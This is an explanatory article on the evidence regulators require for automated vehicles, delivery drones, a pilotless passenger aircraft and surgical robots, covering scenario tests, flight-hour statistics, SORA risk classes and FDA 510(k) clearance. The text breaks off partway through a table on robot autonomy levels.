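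This driver is slower than the system has to be. In the earlier example, the closing speed was 20 km/h. If the other car's drift becomes noticeable 0.72 seconds before the clock starts, the model driver needs a time to collision of about 1.1 seconds, or a gap of 6 metres, to avoid the crash. Under the formula, the system must avoid it with 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. The regulation acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a careful human could not.

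In the second model, the driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. The two modeled drivers won't always avoid the same crashes, so whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on which model the maker picks.

Either driver sets a higher standard than the human average that Waymo uses as its benchmark. But the comparison covers only what happens after a hazard appears. Careful people also prevent crashes by keeping their distance from an erratic driver or slowing down near a school, and a system that does the same gets no credit when it is compared with a braking model.

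The UN's broader rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185, rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, keeps the competent and careful driver as a general point of comparison. No method is presumed better than the others, and makers would be asked to explain how they apply the concept.

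### What the EU demands of fully automated vehicles

The EU regulation requires the maker to show that its vehicle is no riskier than manually driven vehicles in similar services, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The maker produces most of the evidence. The approval authority, or a test organisation acting for it, spot-checks the documents and must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

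These tests cover situations that occur in the vehicle's design domain, such as lane keeping, junctions, roundabouts, road works, obstacles, cut-ins and parking. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit a hidden pedestrian at 30 km/h and still comply.

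Testers also create faults, for instance by feeding false signals to a component, and check that the vehicle reacts as described in the documents. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the system for known tests. The authority relies on the manufacturer's own demonstration for untested conditions.

Simulation can support the maker's case but can't replace the minimum physical tests. The maker must also show that the simulator deserves to be believed. It has to:

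- explain what the models leave out and which scenarios they can represent;
- compare simulated results with physical tests, and justify the difference it is willing to tolerate;
- check the code for numerical and logical errors;
- record the data behind the models and the training of the people who use them;
- keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, and be able to repeat any run that involved chance.

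These checks are sensible, but most concern how carefully the maker built and used the simulator. A carefully built simulator can still be wrong about, say, how a wet road reflects headlights into a camera. Only the comparison with physical tests would reveal that error, and only if the maker ran those tests on a wet road at night.

In a footnote, the regulation also suggests an indicative level of safety for bringing such vehicles to market: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The Commission derived this from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. For a vehicle that averages 25 miles per hour, the suggested level equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013.

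No maker could demonstrate this by test driving. Under the 3/n rule, it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. The number is a design target, which the maker supports with scenario results, analysis of possible failures and estimates of how often each hazard occurs. It takes years of service to find out whether the vehicle meets the target.

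### Which vehicles the EU has approved

It isn't clear which vehicles, if any, hold an approval under the regulation. The European Commission (2026) told a member of the European Parliament in January that such approvals were already possible. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can issue them, and its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists what applicants must submit, including a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system.

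Several better-known German projects don't show that anyone received approval under these rules. Huang (2026), in *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany*, reported that the KBA gave the Chinese company Momenta a nationwide permit for Level 4 testing in 2026. Volkswagen's self-driving vans in Hamburg were carrying passengers in July 2026 with safety operators still on board, according to Popa (2026), in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*. Autocar Professional's *Mercedes-Benz and Bosch driverless parking system gets approval for commercial use* (2022) reported a full commercial approval for one parking garage at Stuttgart Airport. Germany already had its own Level 4 rules by then, so that approval doesn't show that anyone had used the EU's. The Dutch vehicle authority tested Tesla's supervised system under a separate exemption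 procedure.

One reason for makers to hold back is a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, which the Commission called the biggest remaining barrier. The limit also slows the collection of evidence. Even 1,500 vehicles driving nonstop would need more than two years to reach 30 million hours.

The European Commission has started to lift the limit where the danger is lowest. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. At these speeds the Commission could drop the time-to-collision thresholds and require the car to avoid every collision with people or objects in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the foot of a ramp, and check that the car stops. The manufacturer specifies the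 size of that object, so the test is easier if it chooses one the size of an adult rather than a toddler, though the authority can ask for extra scenarios.

### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

Suppose a driverless car passes 90 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the tests fairly represent the difficult situations it will meet on the road. If it meets such a situation once every 10,000 miles, it will fail about once every 100,000 miles. If it meets one every million miles, it will fail about once every 10 million. The same test score is therefore consistent with failure rates per mile that differ by a factor of 100.

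Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that a regulator would need as the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario. In simplified form it is

probability of failure = sum of p(x) × f(x) over all scenarios x,

where p(x) is the share of real driving that scenario x makes up, and f(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. A set of scenario tests reveals f(x) for the chosen scenarios. It provides no values for p(x), and nothing at all about scenarios that nobody chose.

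Makers often report coverage instead, meaning the share of scenario types or parameter combinations they have tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage also depends on how testers divide continuous quantities. Someone who tests gaps of 5, 10 and 15 metres can claim to have covered the range, although the car may fail at 7 metres.

They compare this to a problem that software engineers have studied for decades. Driving ordinary miles resembles random testing, in which each situation turns up as often as it does in use, so testers can calculate a failure rate directly from the results. Scenario testing is more like a search for bugs. It may find more of them, but that doesn't necessarily make a product much safer. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation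 on average. Fixing a hundred such faults would improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

Zhao and colleagues concluded from proof-of-concept models that neither method is always better. Scenario tests can support an estimate of real-world risk if testers know how often each type of scenario occurs and how the values within it are distributed. Recorded traffic can supply those numbers for a common manoeuvre such as a cut-in, but there may be no usable data for a rare event such as a mattress falling off a truck in fog.

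Simulation adds its own error. If a car completes 3 million simulated scenarios, drawn in realistic proportions, without failing, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below one in a million by the 3/n rule. But if the maker has compared the simulator with reality in 300 physical tests and found no disagreement, that rules out only disagreement rates above one in 100. The car could still fail in nearly one real scenario out of 100. On these figures alone, the simulated runs add nothing to what the physical tests had shown. The maker can justify a lower estimate if it has independent reasons to trust the simulator, as it might for the physics of braking. Such reasons are weaker for the behaviour of other drivers, or for how a learned vision system responds to simulated images.

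### A licence test and a crash-rate estimate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests for an independent examiner. One checks basic skills in known scenarios, and the other estimates a crash rate. Neither requires access to the software, so an examiner could use them on an end-to-end system, in which one large learned model turns sensor input directly into driving commands.

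The Driver Licensing Test has 14 urban scenarios, representing 71.5% of the crashes in the chosen design domain. To build the cut-in scenario, its developers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and worked out how hard the drivers braked. They graded each test case by how hard the car would have to brake. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99% of the recorded cut-ins, and they discarded cases that no driver in the data could have handled. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once.

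Three attempts are not many for software that behaves slightly differently each time. A car that crashes in one attempt out of ten would still get through all three attempts at a given case 73% of the time. The large number of cases partly makes up for this, because a general weakness has many chances to show up.

The Driving Intelligence Test simulates whole trips through traffic modelled on recorded human driving. Crashes are so rare in realistic traffic that simulating it directly would be very slow, so the simulator makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and then corrects for it. If it makes a certain reckless cut-in 1,000 times as common as in real life, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, supplies the weights that ordinary scenario tests lack, and the estimate is unbiased as long as the traffic model matches real traffic.

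The team ran both tests in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system. The system failed the licensing test, passing six of 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract but eight according to its introduction. The second test estimated the system's crash rate at 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

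A system this weak is easy to detect. It is harder to distinguish a car that crashes half as often as people do from one that crashes twice as often, and a small error in the traffic model could reverse the result of that comparison. So far, physical trials have shown only that the method is practical. On a test track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed the two scenarios the team tried, but this is little evidence of how it would perform in the other 12.

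Liu and colleagues also cite research in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that pattern holds, a test programme of mainly dramatic emergencies would miss much of the risk.

### Planned tests in China and the United States

China has had voluntary national standards for testing automated driving functions on tracks since 2022 and on public roads since 2024. In 2025 its industry ministry was drafting a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems.

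In the United States, NHTSA is planning a standard for how driverless vehicles drive (rulemaking number RIN 2127-AM99). In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" an autonomous vehicle should have and how to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison hopes to complete the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

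The announcement followed a series of failures in situations that people handle routinely. Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Scenario tests work well for such faults because the situations are common, the right response is clear, and a tester can set up a school bus with its stop arm out in a few minutes. A car that fails has a problem worth fixing, even if its overall crash rate is low.

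Morrison wants the standards to be objective enough that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Self-certification requires this because manufacturers judge their own vehicles. But a manufacturer that knows the exact tests can train its software to pass them, and the software may then do worse in slightly different situations. NHTSA could reduce this risk by publishing ranges of speeds, distances and road layouts, and choosing the specific values itself when it buys a car to test.

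## Flight hours without failure, and limits on where drones fly

A small drone can make thousands of test flights in a few months, and a crash in an empty field hurts nobody. Aviation authorities rely on both facts. The FAA has certified a delivery drone largely on the basis of test flights without a serious failure, and European authorities ask for less evidence for flights over fewer people.

### Durability and reliability testing

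For conventional aircraft, the FAA checks design requirements component by component, through inspection, analysis or tests. When it proposed criteria for the Matternet M2 delivery drone in the Federal Register (2020), it argued that testing the reliability of the whole aircraft would achieve the same safety objective for such a small, simple aircraft. It calls this durability and reliability testing.

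Only "low-risk" drones qualify. ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance that followed several makers through the process, lists the conditions. The drone may have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, must stay within 400 feet of the ground and must have a radio link that lets the pilot intervene. One pilot may control up to 20 aircraft. Drones may fly over people, but not over open-air crowds or into known icing conditions.

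The maker describes where and how the drone will fly, then must test it in flight across that whole range of conditions, including the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and battery charge. Pilots of average skill fly the tests, and mechanics may do only the maintenance in the manual. The drone fails if it crashes, goes out of control, leaves its permitted area or makes an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Once an aircraft starts the programme, the maker must report all of its flights, so it can't leave out bad ones.

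In a second set of tests, the maker deliberately cuts a motor, the radio link, the satellite positioning or the control station at the most critical phase of flight. The standard for passing is lower in these tests, because the drone may come down, for example under a parachute, as long as it stays under control and inside its area.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), a guide from an industry standards body, calls for at least three identical aircraft with fixed hardware and software. A maker that wants one pilot to fly ten drones must put ten in the air together for a complete mission. It must also trigger failures in at least three of them at once and show that the pilot can tell which one needs attention.

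Neither document gives the required number of flight hours, which the FAA sets in a separate paper that it supplies to applicants. The FAA originally based the number on the population density below the drone, so a drone meant for cities had to fly more hours than one meant for farmland. According to ASSURE, the FAA later based it on a "reliability category" instead, which disrupted applicants' budgets and test plans. In the final criteria for another delivery drone, the Flirtey F4.5, the FAA (2022) replaced population density with limits suited to the operating environment the applicant describes. Under the published conditions, a drone's kinetic energy determines whether it may use the method.

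### The Matternet M2

The M2 is a battery-powered drone about 50 inches across that weighs at most 29 pounds. Matternet designed it to carry medical supplies over people and beyond the pilot's sight at up to 45 miles per hour. At that speed it has about 2,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. Even if it fell from 400 feet with no air resistance, it would hit the ground with about 13,500 foot-pounds, a little over half the limit.

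Matternet applied in May 2018. The FAA published final criteria in February 2022, according to its page *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. That September, Matternet (2022) announced the certificate, the first for a non-military drone in the United States. The FAA had initially estimated that the process would take 90 days. ASSURE found that after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight tests, and some had given up.

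Before certification, Matternet's drones had delivered medical goods with UPS for three years under an exemption. Aerospace America reported that the certificate let Matternet continue this work and start operating with other licensed air carriers.

The public record doesn't show how many hours the M2 flew to earn its certificate. *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, an account by Matternet's law firm, Hogan Lovells, refers to "thousands of flights". If 3,000 flights of 15 minutes each counted towards the test and none ended in a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 flights, or one in 250 hours, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, twenty drones each making ten deliveries a day could have a serious failure every five days.

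That would be intolerable for an airliner but may be acceptable for a 29-pound drone, because most failures would hurt nobody. This tolerance makes the method possible. Authorities expect no more than about one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly the three billion hours needed to demonstrate that, so authorities have to examine the design.

### What the flight tests can miss

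Durability and reliability testing treats the drone largely as a black box. The maker must test all software that could affect safety, track every change to it and record defects. The maker doesn't have to show how the software reaches its decisions or that engineers followed a particular process to write it. This suits small companies with unusual designs and, in principle, drones that run on a learned model. But the tests reveal only faults that occur during the test flights and that the FAA counts as failures.

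Drones get little testing in extreme conditions, and thousands of flight hours in mild weather don't make up for this. The ASTM practice requires at least three flights at each temperature limit. A drone that crashed on one in five flights in extreme cold would still complete three in a row about half the time.

Three aircraft also can't represent every unit a factory will build. A bad batch of batteries might first appear in the fiftieth aircraft. A software fault can stay hidden until a particular date, map error or sequence of commands triggers it, and then every drone in the fleet may fail together. The 3/n rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that failures are independent.

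Some dangerous events don't count as failures. For example, a drone that follows its route into the path of a helicopter has not lost control or left its area. The proposed M2 criteria required the maker to demonstrate that the drone could detect and avoid other aircraft only if the maker asked for approval of that function. A safe flight also depends on the control station and other ground equipment, as the FAA acknowledged when it reconsidered its approach to low-risk drones. The FAA had proposed criteria for the M2 as a whole system, but the final criteria it announced were for the unmanned aircraft.

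### Reducing the number of people at risk

The danger to people on the ground can be written as a product:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per hour × area hit in a crash × people per unit of area × chance that a person hit dies.

Suppose a drone flies over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, crashes once every 1,000 hours, and hits an area of 10 square metres each time. If everyone is outdoors, each crash hits 0.02 people on average, so the drone hits someone about once every 50,000 hours. Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, it would hit someone about once every 5 million hours.

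An operator that moves its route to the farmland can therefore accept a crash rate 100 times as high for the same risk. Under the 3/n rule, it then needs only a hundredth as many failure-free hours. Changing the route provides no new information about the drone, and the operator's evidence supports flights over farmland only.

For medium-risk flights, the EU uses a procedure built on this trade, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities. The figures below are from version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024.

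The operator first describes the flight and finds its **ground risk class**, which depends on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. Each step up in class represents roughly ten times the risk.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m wide and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
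| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The operator can lower this class by arguing that buildings shelter most people, flying only at hours when few people are about, or fitting a parachute that softens the impact. Each reduction requires its own evidence. If the class stays above 7, SORA doesn't apply and the aircraft needs full certification.

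The next step is the **air risk class**, which ranges from *a*, where the drone will almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*, which includes the airspace around busy airports. Low flights in uncontrolled airspace start at *b* over the countryside and *c* over towns. The operator can lower the class by showing that local traffic is lighter than usual or by avoiding certain places and times. The resulting class determines how much of the collision risk the drone's avoidance measures must remove, which is about a third in *b*, two thirds in *c* and 90% in *d*.

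The two classes together give the assurance level, which SORA calls the SAIL:

| Ground risk class | Air *a* | Air *b* | Air *c* | Air *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The level determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, which cover the drone's design, maintenance, crew training and procedures. For the least demanding objectives, the operator declares that it complies. Stricter ones require supporting evidence, and the strictest require a check by a competent outside party. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) verifies the drone's design at level IV, and the drone needs a type certificate at levels V and VI.

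The operator must also show that the drone won't stray into a neighboring area that is more crowded, often by using an independent system that can end the flight. Otherwise, a company could get a lenient assessment for flying just outside a football stadium.

### A parcel drone over a suburb

A delivery drone 1.5 metres wide might fly at 20 metres per second, below 120 metres, over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk class would be 6 and its air risk class *c*, so it would start at level V.

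The operator claims one reduction because most residents are indoors and another for a tested parachute. This brings the ground class down to 4 and the level to IV. Reducing the ground class further would not lower the level, because air class *c* never gives less than level IV. If the operator can show that few helicopters fly over the suburb, the air class falls to *b* and the level to III. Rerouting the flights over a district with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre would then lower the level to II, provided the operator can still claim the reduction for residents being indoors.

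SORA's underlying model links each level to a tolerable rate of losing control of the drone. The last column applies the 3/n rule to that rate.

| Flight plan | Ground class | Air class | Level | Tolerable loss of control | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigations | 6 | *c* | V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| Shelter and parachute | 4 | *c* | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
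| Light air traffic as well | 4 | *b* | III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Less populated route as well | 3 | *b* | II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |

Operators may use design analysis, recognised standards or past service instead of flying these hours. If they do fly them, the mitigations cut the hours the same drone needs by a factor of a thousand from the first row to the last.

The calculation depends on accurate figures for people and traffic. Census data don't show how many residents are outdoors on a sunny weekend or gathered at a school sports day. SORA limits risk per flight hour, not per year, and its target for people on the ground is no more than one death per million flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would fly almost 3 million hours a year, so it could meet the target and still kill about three people a year. An authority that assesses one small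 operation at a time may never consider that total.

### EHang's pilotless passenger aircraft

Route restrictions protect people on the ground but do much less for anyone on board. China's aviation authority, the CAAC, faced this problem with the EH216-S, a 16-propeller electric aircraft from the Chinese company EHang. It carries two passengers without a pilot and flies preset routes while staff on the ground monitor it.

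The CAAC accepted EHang's application in January 2021 and wrote special conditions for the aircraft because the existing rules were written for aircraft with a pilot. In October 2023 it issued a type certificate, the world's first for a pilotless passenger aircraft of this kind. According to EHang, the tests covered the structure, flight performance, batteries, software, crash protection, radio link and ground control station. This was a much broader examination of the design than the M2 received.

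EHang also said it had made more than 40,000 trial flights. Even if none of them had a failure that would have killed a passenger, that record would rule out only a rate of such failures above about one in 13,000 flights. Scheduled airlines have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. The approval therefore has to rest mainly on the design review and component tests, and the company's announcements give too little detail for outsiders to judge those.

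After receiving the type certificate, EHang still needed a production certificate, which it received in April 2024, and any company that wanted to carry paying passengers needed an operator's certificate. The CAAC issued the first two operator's certificates in March 2025, to an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture in Hefei. The two companies began with sightseeing flights at designated sites rather than trips across a city. This limits the number of passengers and keeps the aircraft near people who can respond to a problem, but each passenger's safety still depends on the aircraft working.

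### Part 108

The United States has been preparing to replace case-by-case permission for flights beyond the pilot's sight with a general rule, Part 108. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. It missed a February deadline set by an executive order (DroneXL, 2026) and sent the final rule to the White House for review in July. The review was still under way on December 3, 2026, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the final rule's content was not yet public, so only the proposal shows what evidence the FAA might accept.

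Under the proposal, makers would no longer need the kind of certificate that Matternet spent four years obtaining. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes a new "airworthiness acceptance", based on standards that industry bodies write. This is closer to how American carmakers certify their own cars. How much evidence it requires will depend on which standards the FAA accepts and how closely it checks the makers' claims.

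According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), the new route would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including payload, about 45 times the weight of an M2. At the proposed top speed of 87 knots, a drone of that weight would have about 440,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, nearly 18 times the limit for durability and reliability testing.

The FAA again sought to control that risk by limiting people's exposure to it. PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators' Sight* summarises the limits, which include restrictions for each population-density category and a ban on flights over open-air crowds. The proposal would not require pilot certificates. In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA reasoned that the pilot's role changes as drones become more autonomous. If so, evidence about the drone has to cover work a licensed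 pilot would otherwise do.

The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way. Today drones give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Drone makers would then have less need to prove that their drones can detect such aircraft. But the pilot of a small plane may not be able to see a drone in time to avoid it, so the change could reduce the evidence required without reducing the risk. The FAA reopened comments on the issue in January 2026. Ryan also cites a later Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

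### Learned software in aircraft

For crewed aircraft, authorities have long judged software by how engineers develop it. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. The process is stricter for software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, tests must exercise every condition within each decision in the code.

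This doesn't work for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway in haze" to particular ones. A test can run every line of the program and still reveal little about how the network will respond to an unfamiliar image.

EASA set out its answer, "learning assurance", in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will work and shows that its data represent them. It measures how well the network performs on test data kept separate from the training data, and checks that the network still performs well on the aircraft's computer. It also has to consider how the crew will understand the output and what will detect a wrong output in flight.

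In November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, with a second to follow that would apply the rules to particular fields. The first covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not the most autonomous systems, which act without close human supervision. It also covers models that stop learning before they enter service. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA similarly separated "learned" systems, which are fixed after training, from "learning" ones, which keep changing in use, and recommended starting with low-risk applications.

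Data checks, like scenario coverage for cars, can't include a hazard that nobody has listed. Test images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because successive frames from the same approach are nearly alike and don't count as independent trials. If a network's mistake could bring down an airliner, the developer therefore needs another safeguard, such as a conventional system that checks the output or a pilot with time to intervene.

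A small delivery drone can avoid much of this work because the M2's criteria required software tests and flight results, not a particular development method. The EU also requires little evidence about software at SORA's lowest levels. Such a drone could carry a neural network that no authority would accept in an airliner, as long as it flew where a failure was unlikely to hurt anyone.

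## Clinical evidence and comparison with earlier surgical devices

A surgical robot has to work inside a patient, so its maker can't reduce risk by keeping it away from people, as a drone operator can. The FDA looks at what the robot is for and how closely it resembles devices that surgeons already use. A maker whose robot does much the same job as an earlier one may not need a clinical trial.

### Three routes to the American market

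The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. It treats all surgical robots as class II, or moderate risk, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

Most of these robots reach the market through **510(k) clearance**, a process named after a section of the law, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The maker chooses the older device, called the "predicate", and both devices must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and test data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device.

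**De Novo classification** is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no suitable predicate. The FDA weighs the device's own benefits and risks. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type and sets "special controls" that every later device of that type must meet. Later makers can apply for 510(k) clearance using the first device as their predicate. A robot need not be autonomous to take this route. Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which a surgeon operates from a console, received De Novo authorisation in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026).

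**Premarket approval** is for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, almost always with clinical trials. The FDA required premarket approval for the excimer lasers that reshape the cornea to correct eyesight. *Surgery 4.0* (2026), a review of automation in operating rooms, rates these lasers as highly autonomous because they remove tissue in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set them up, although few people call them robots.

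Makers draw on four kinds of test:

| Test | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Engineers measure how accurately and quickly the arms follow commands, and what happens when a part fails | How living tissue responds |
| Animal or cadaver | Surgeons perform the procedure on live animals, which bleed, or on cadavers, which have human anatomy | How patients recover |
| Human factors | Surgeons and nurses use the robot in a mock operating room while observers record their mistakes | Rare mistakes under real pressure |
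| Clinical trial | Surgeons treat patients, ideally assigned at random to the robot or the usual operation | Rare harms, and late ones unless follow-up is long |

A 510(k) application can rely on bench tests alone if they answer the questions raised by the device's differences from its predicate. In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on applications for surgeon-controlled robots. Its topics include delays between command and movement, instrument positioning, software, clinical data and training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the agency to address questions about animal testing and simulation.

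### The da Vinci as a surgeon's instrument

The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, is the best-known robot that surgeons control from a console. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that such a device "is not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The da Vinci's regulatory category is "endoscope and accessories".

When the FDA cleared the da Vinci for general keyhole surgery in 2000, it considered clinical comparisons with conventional instruments. Later models needed less evidence. The application for the IS2000 contained bench tests, a design analysis and a comparison with predicate devices, but no clinical data, according to *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS2000*, an FDA record republished by Innolitics.

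Comparing a new surgical robot with an earlier device makes sense if the robot is an instrument. Engineers can measure whether an arm moves where the surgeon's hand directs it. The surgeon decides where to cut, notices bleeding and switches to open surgery if something goes wrong. If the new arms follow commands as well as the old ones did, there is little reason to expect worse operations.

The argument therefore depends on the surgeon's competence. The FDA expects the manufacturer to provide adequate training but doesn't supervise or accredit it. Bench tests can't show whether patients do better with the robot than without it.

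### How far equivalence can stretch

Critics of 510(k) clearance worry about "predicate creep", in which many small changes, each acceptable when compared with the last model, add up to a device very different from anything tested in patients. If the tests can't detect a 5% increase in complications from one generation to the next, the complication rate could be 63% higher after ten generations (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though every comparison looked satisfactory. New models may well be better than old ones, but comparing each model only with the one before it can't establish that.

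The FDA can also clear a device for a substantially new use without any change to its hardware. In December 2025 it cleared the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes breast tissue but keeps the skin and nipple. FDA (2025) records show that the application changed only the labelling and that the device was technically the same.

The FDA warned in 2019 and 2021 that nobody had established the safety of robotic mastectomy for preventing or treating cancer. It had already cleared robots for other operations common in cancer patients, such as hysterectomy, based on 30 days of follow-up. That is long enough to detect most infections and bleeding, but cancer can return years later.

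A 30-day comparison cannot reveal differences in long-term cancer outcomes, which can be large. *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez et al., 2018) randomly assigned 631 women to keyhole or open surgery. After four and a half years, 86% of the keyhole group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 96.5% of the open-surgery group. Most of the keyhole operations didn't use a robot, and the FDA notes that other studies found no difference in survival.

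In a *Citizen Petition* on behalf of a patient-safety group, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026) asked the FDA to withdraw the mastectomy clearance until long-term cancer results are available. They object that the clearance relied on bench and cadaver tests and on short-term results from a trial that was still running.

*A Prospective, Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of the da Vinci SP* (Kopkash, Piltin and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned women with early breast cancer to robotic or open surgery. Twenty-three surgeons operated at 14 American sites. None of the robotic operations had to be converted to open surgery. Robotic surgery took longer but caused less blood loss, and early outcomes were similar, according to Doximity, a network for doctors. The investigators concluded that experienced centres could safely adopt the robot for carefully selected patients.

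The early results support the claim that trained surgeons can perform the operation with this robot, but they don't show that it controls cancer as well as open surgery does. The clearance led the trial to stop enrolling women before it reached its planned size, according to the American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026). The investigators will follow those already enrolled for five years, but a smaller trial is less likely to detect a difference in recurrence.

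The FDA has acknowledged some of the criticism. Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents* reported that in September 2023 the agency proposed guidance on choosing better predicate devices, on when 510(k) applications need clinical data, and on implants. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the guidance on clinical data as planned.

A manufacturer can submit long-term evidence after its device is in use, as Intuitive did with the da Vinci surgical robot. To remove a cancer precaution from the robot's label for prostate surgery, Intuitive submitted a study of survival among patients who had already had the operation, according to Innolitics. Such a study is faster than a new randomised trial, but surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for the robot, and researchers can correct for this only if the relevant differences between patients were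 recorded.

There is also a practical case for 510(k) clearance. Lee and colleagues point out that premarket approval takes much more time and money, which could keep smaller companies out. A five-year trial of every new camera or wrist joint would finish after the model was out of date. This is a good reason not to require a trial for each modification, but a much weaker one for a new cancer operation, where the main uncertainty is the patient's survival.

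### How many cleared robots act by themselves

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, adapted the levels of driving automation to medicine and proposed six levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records from 2015 to 2023, identified 49 surgical robots, and classified each one using a five-level version of the scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
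|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
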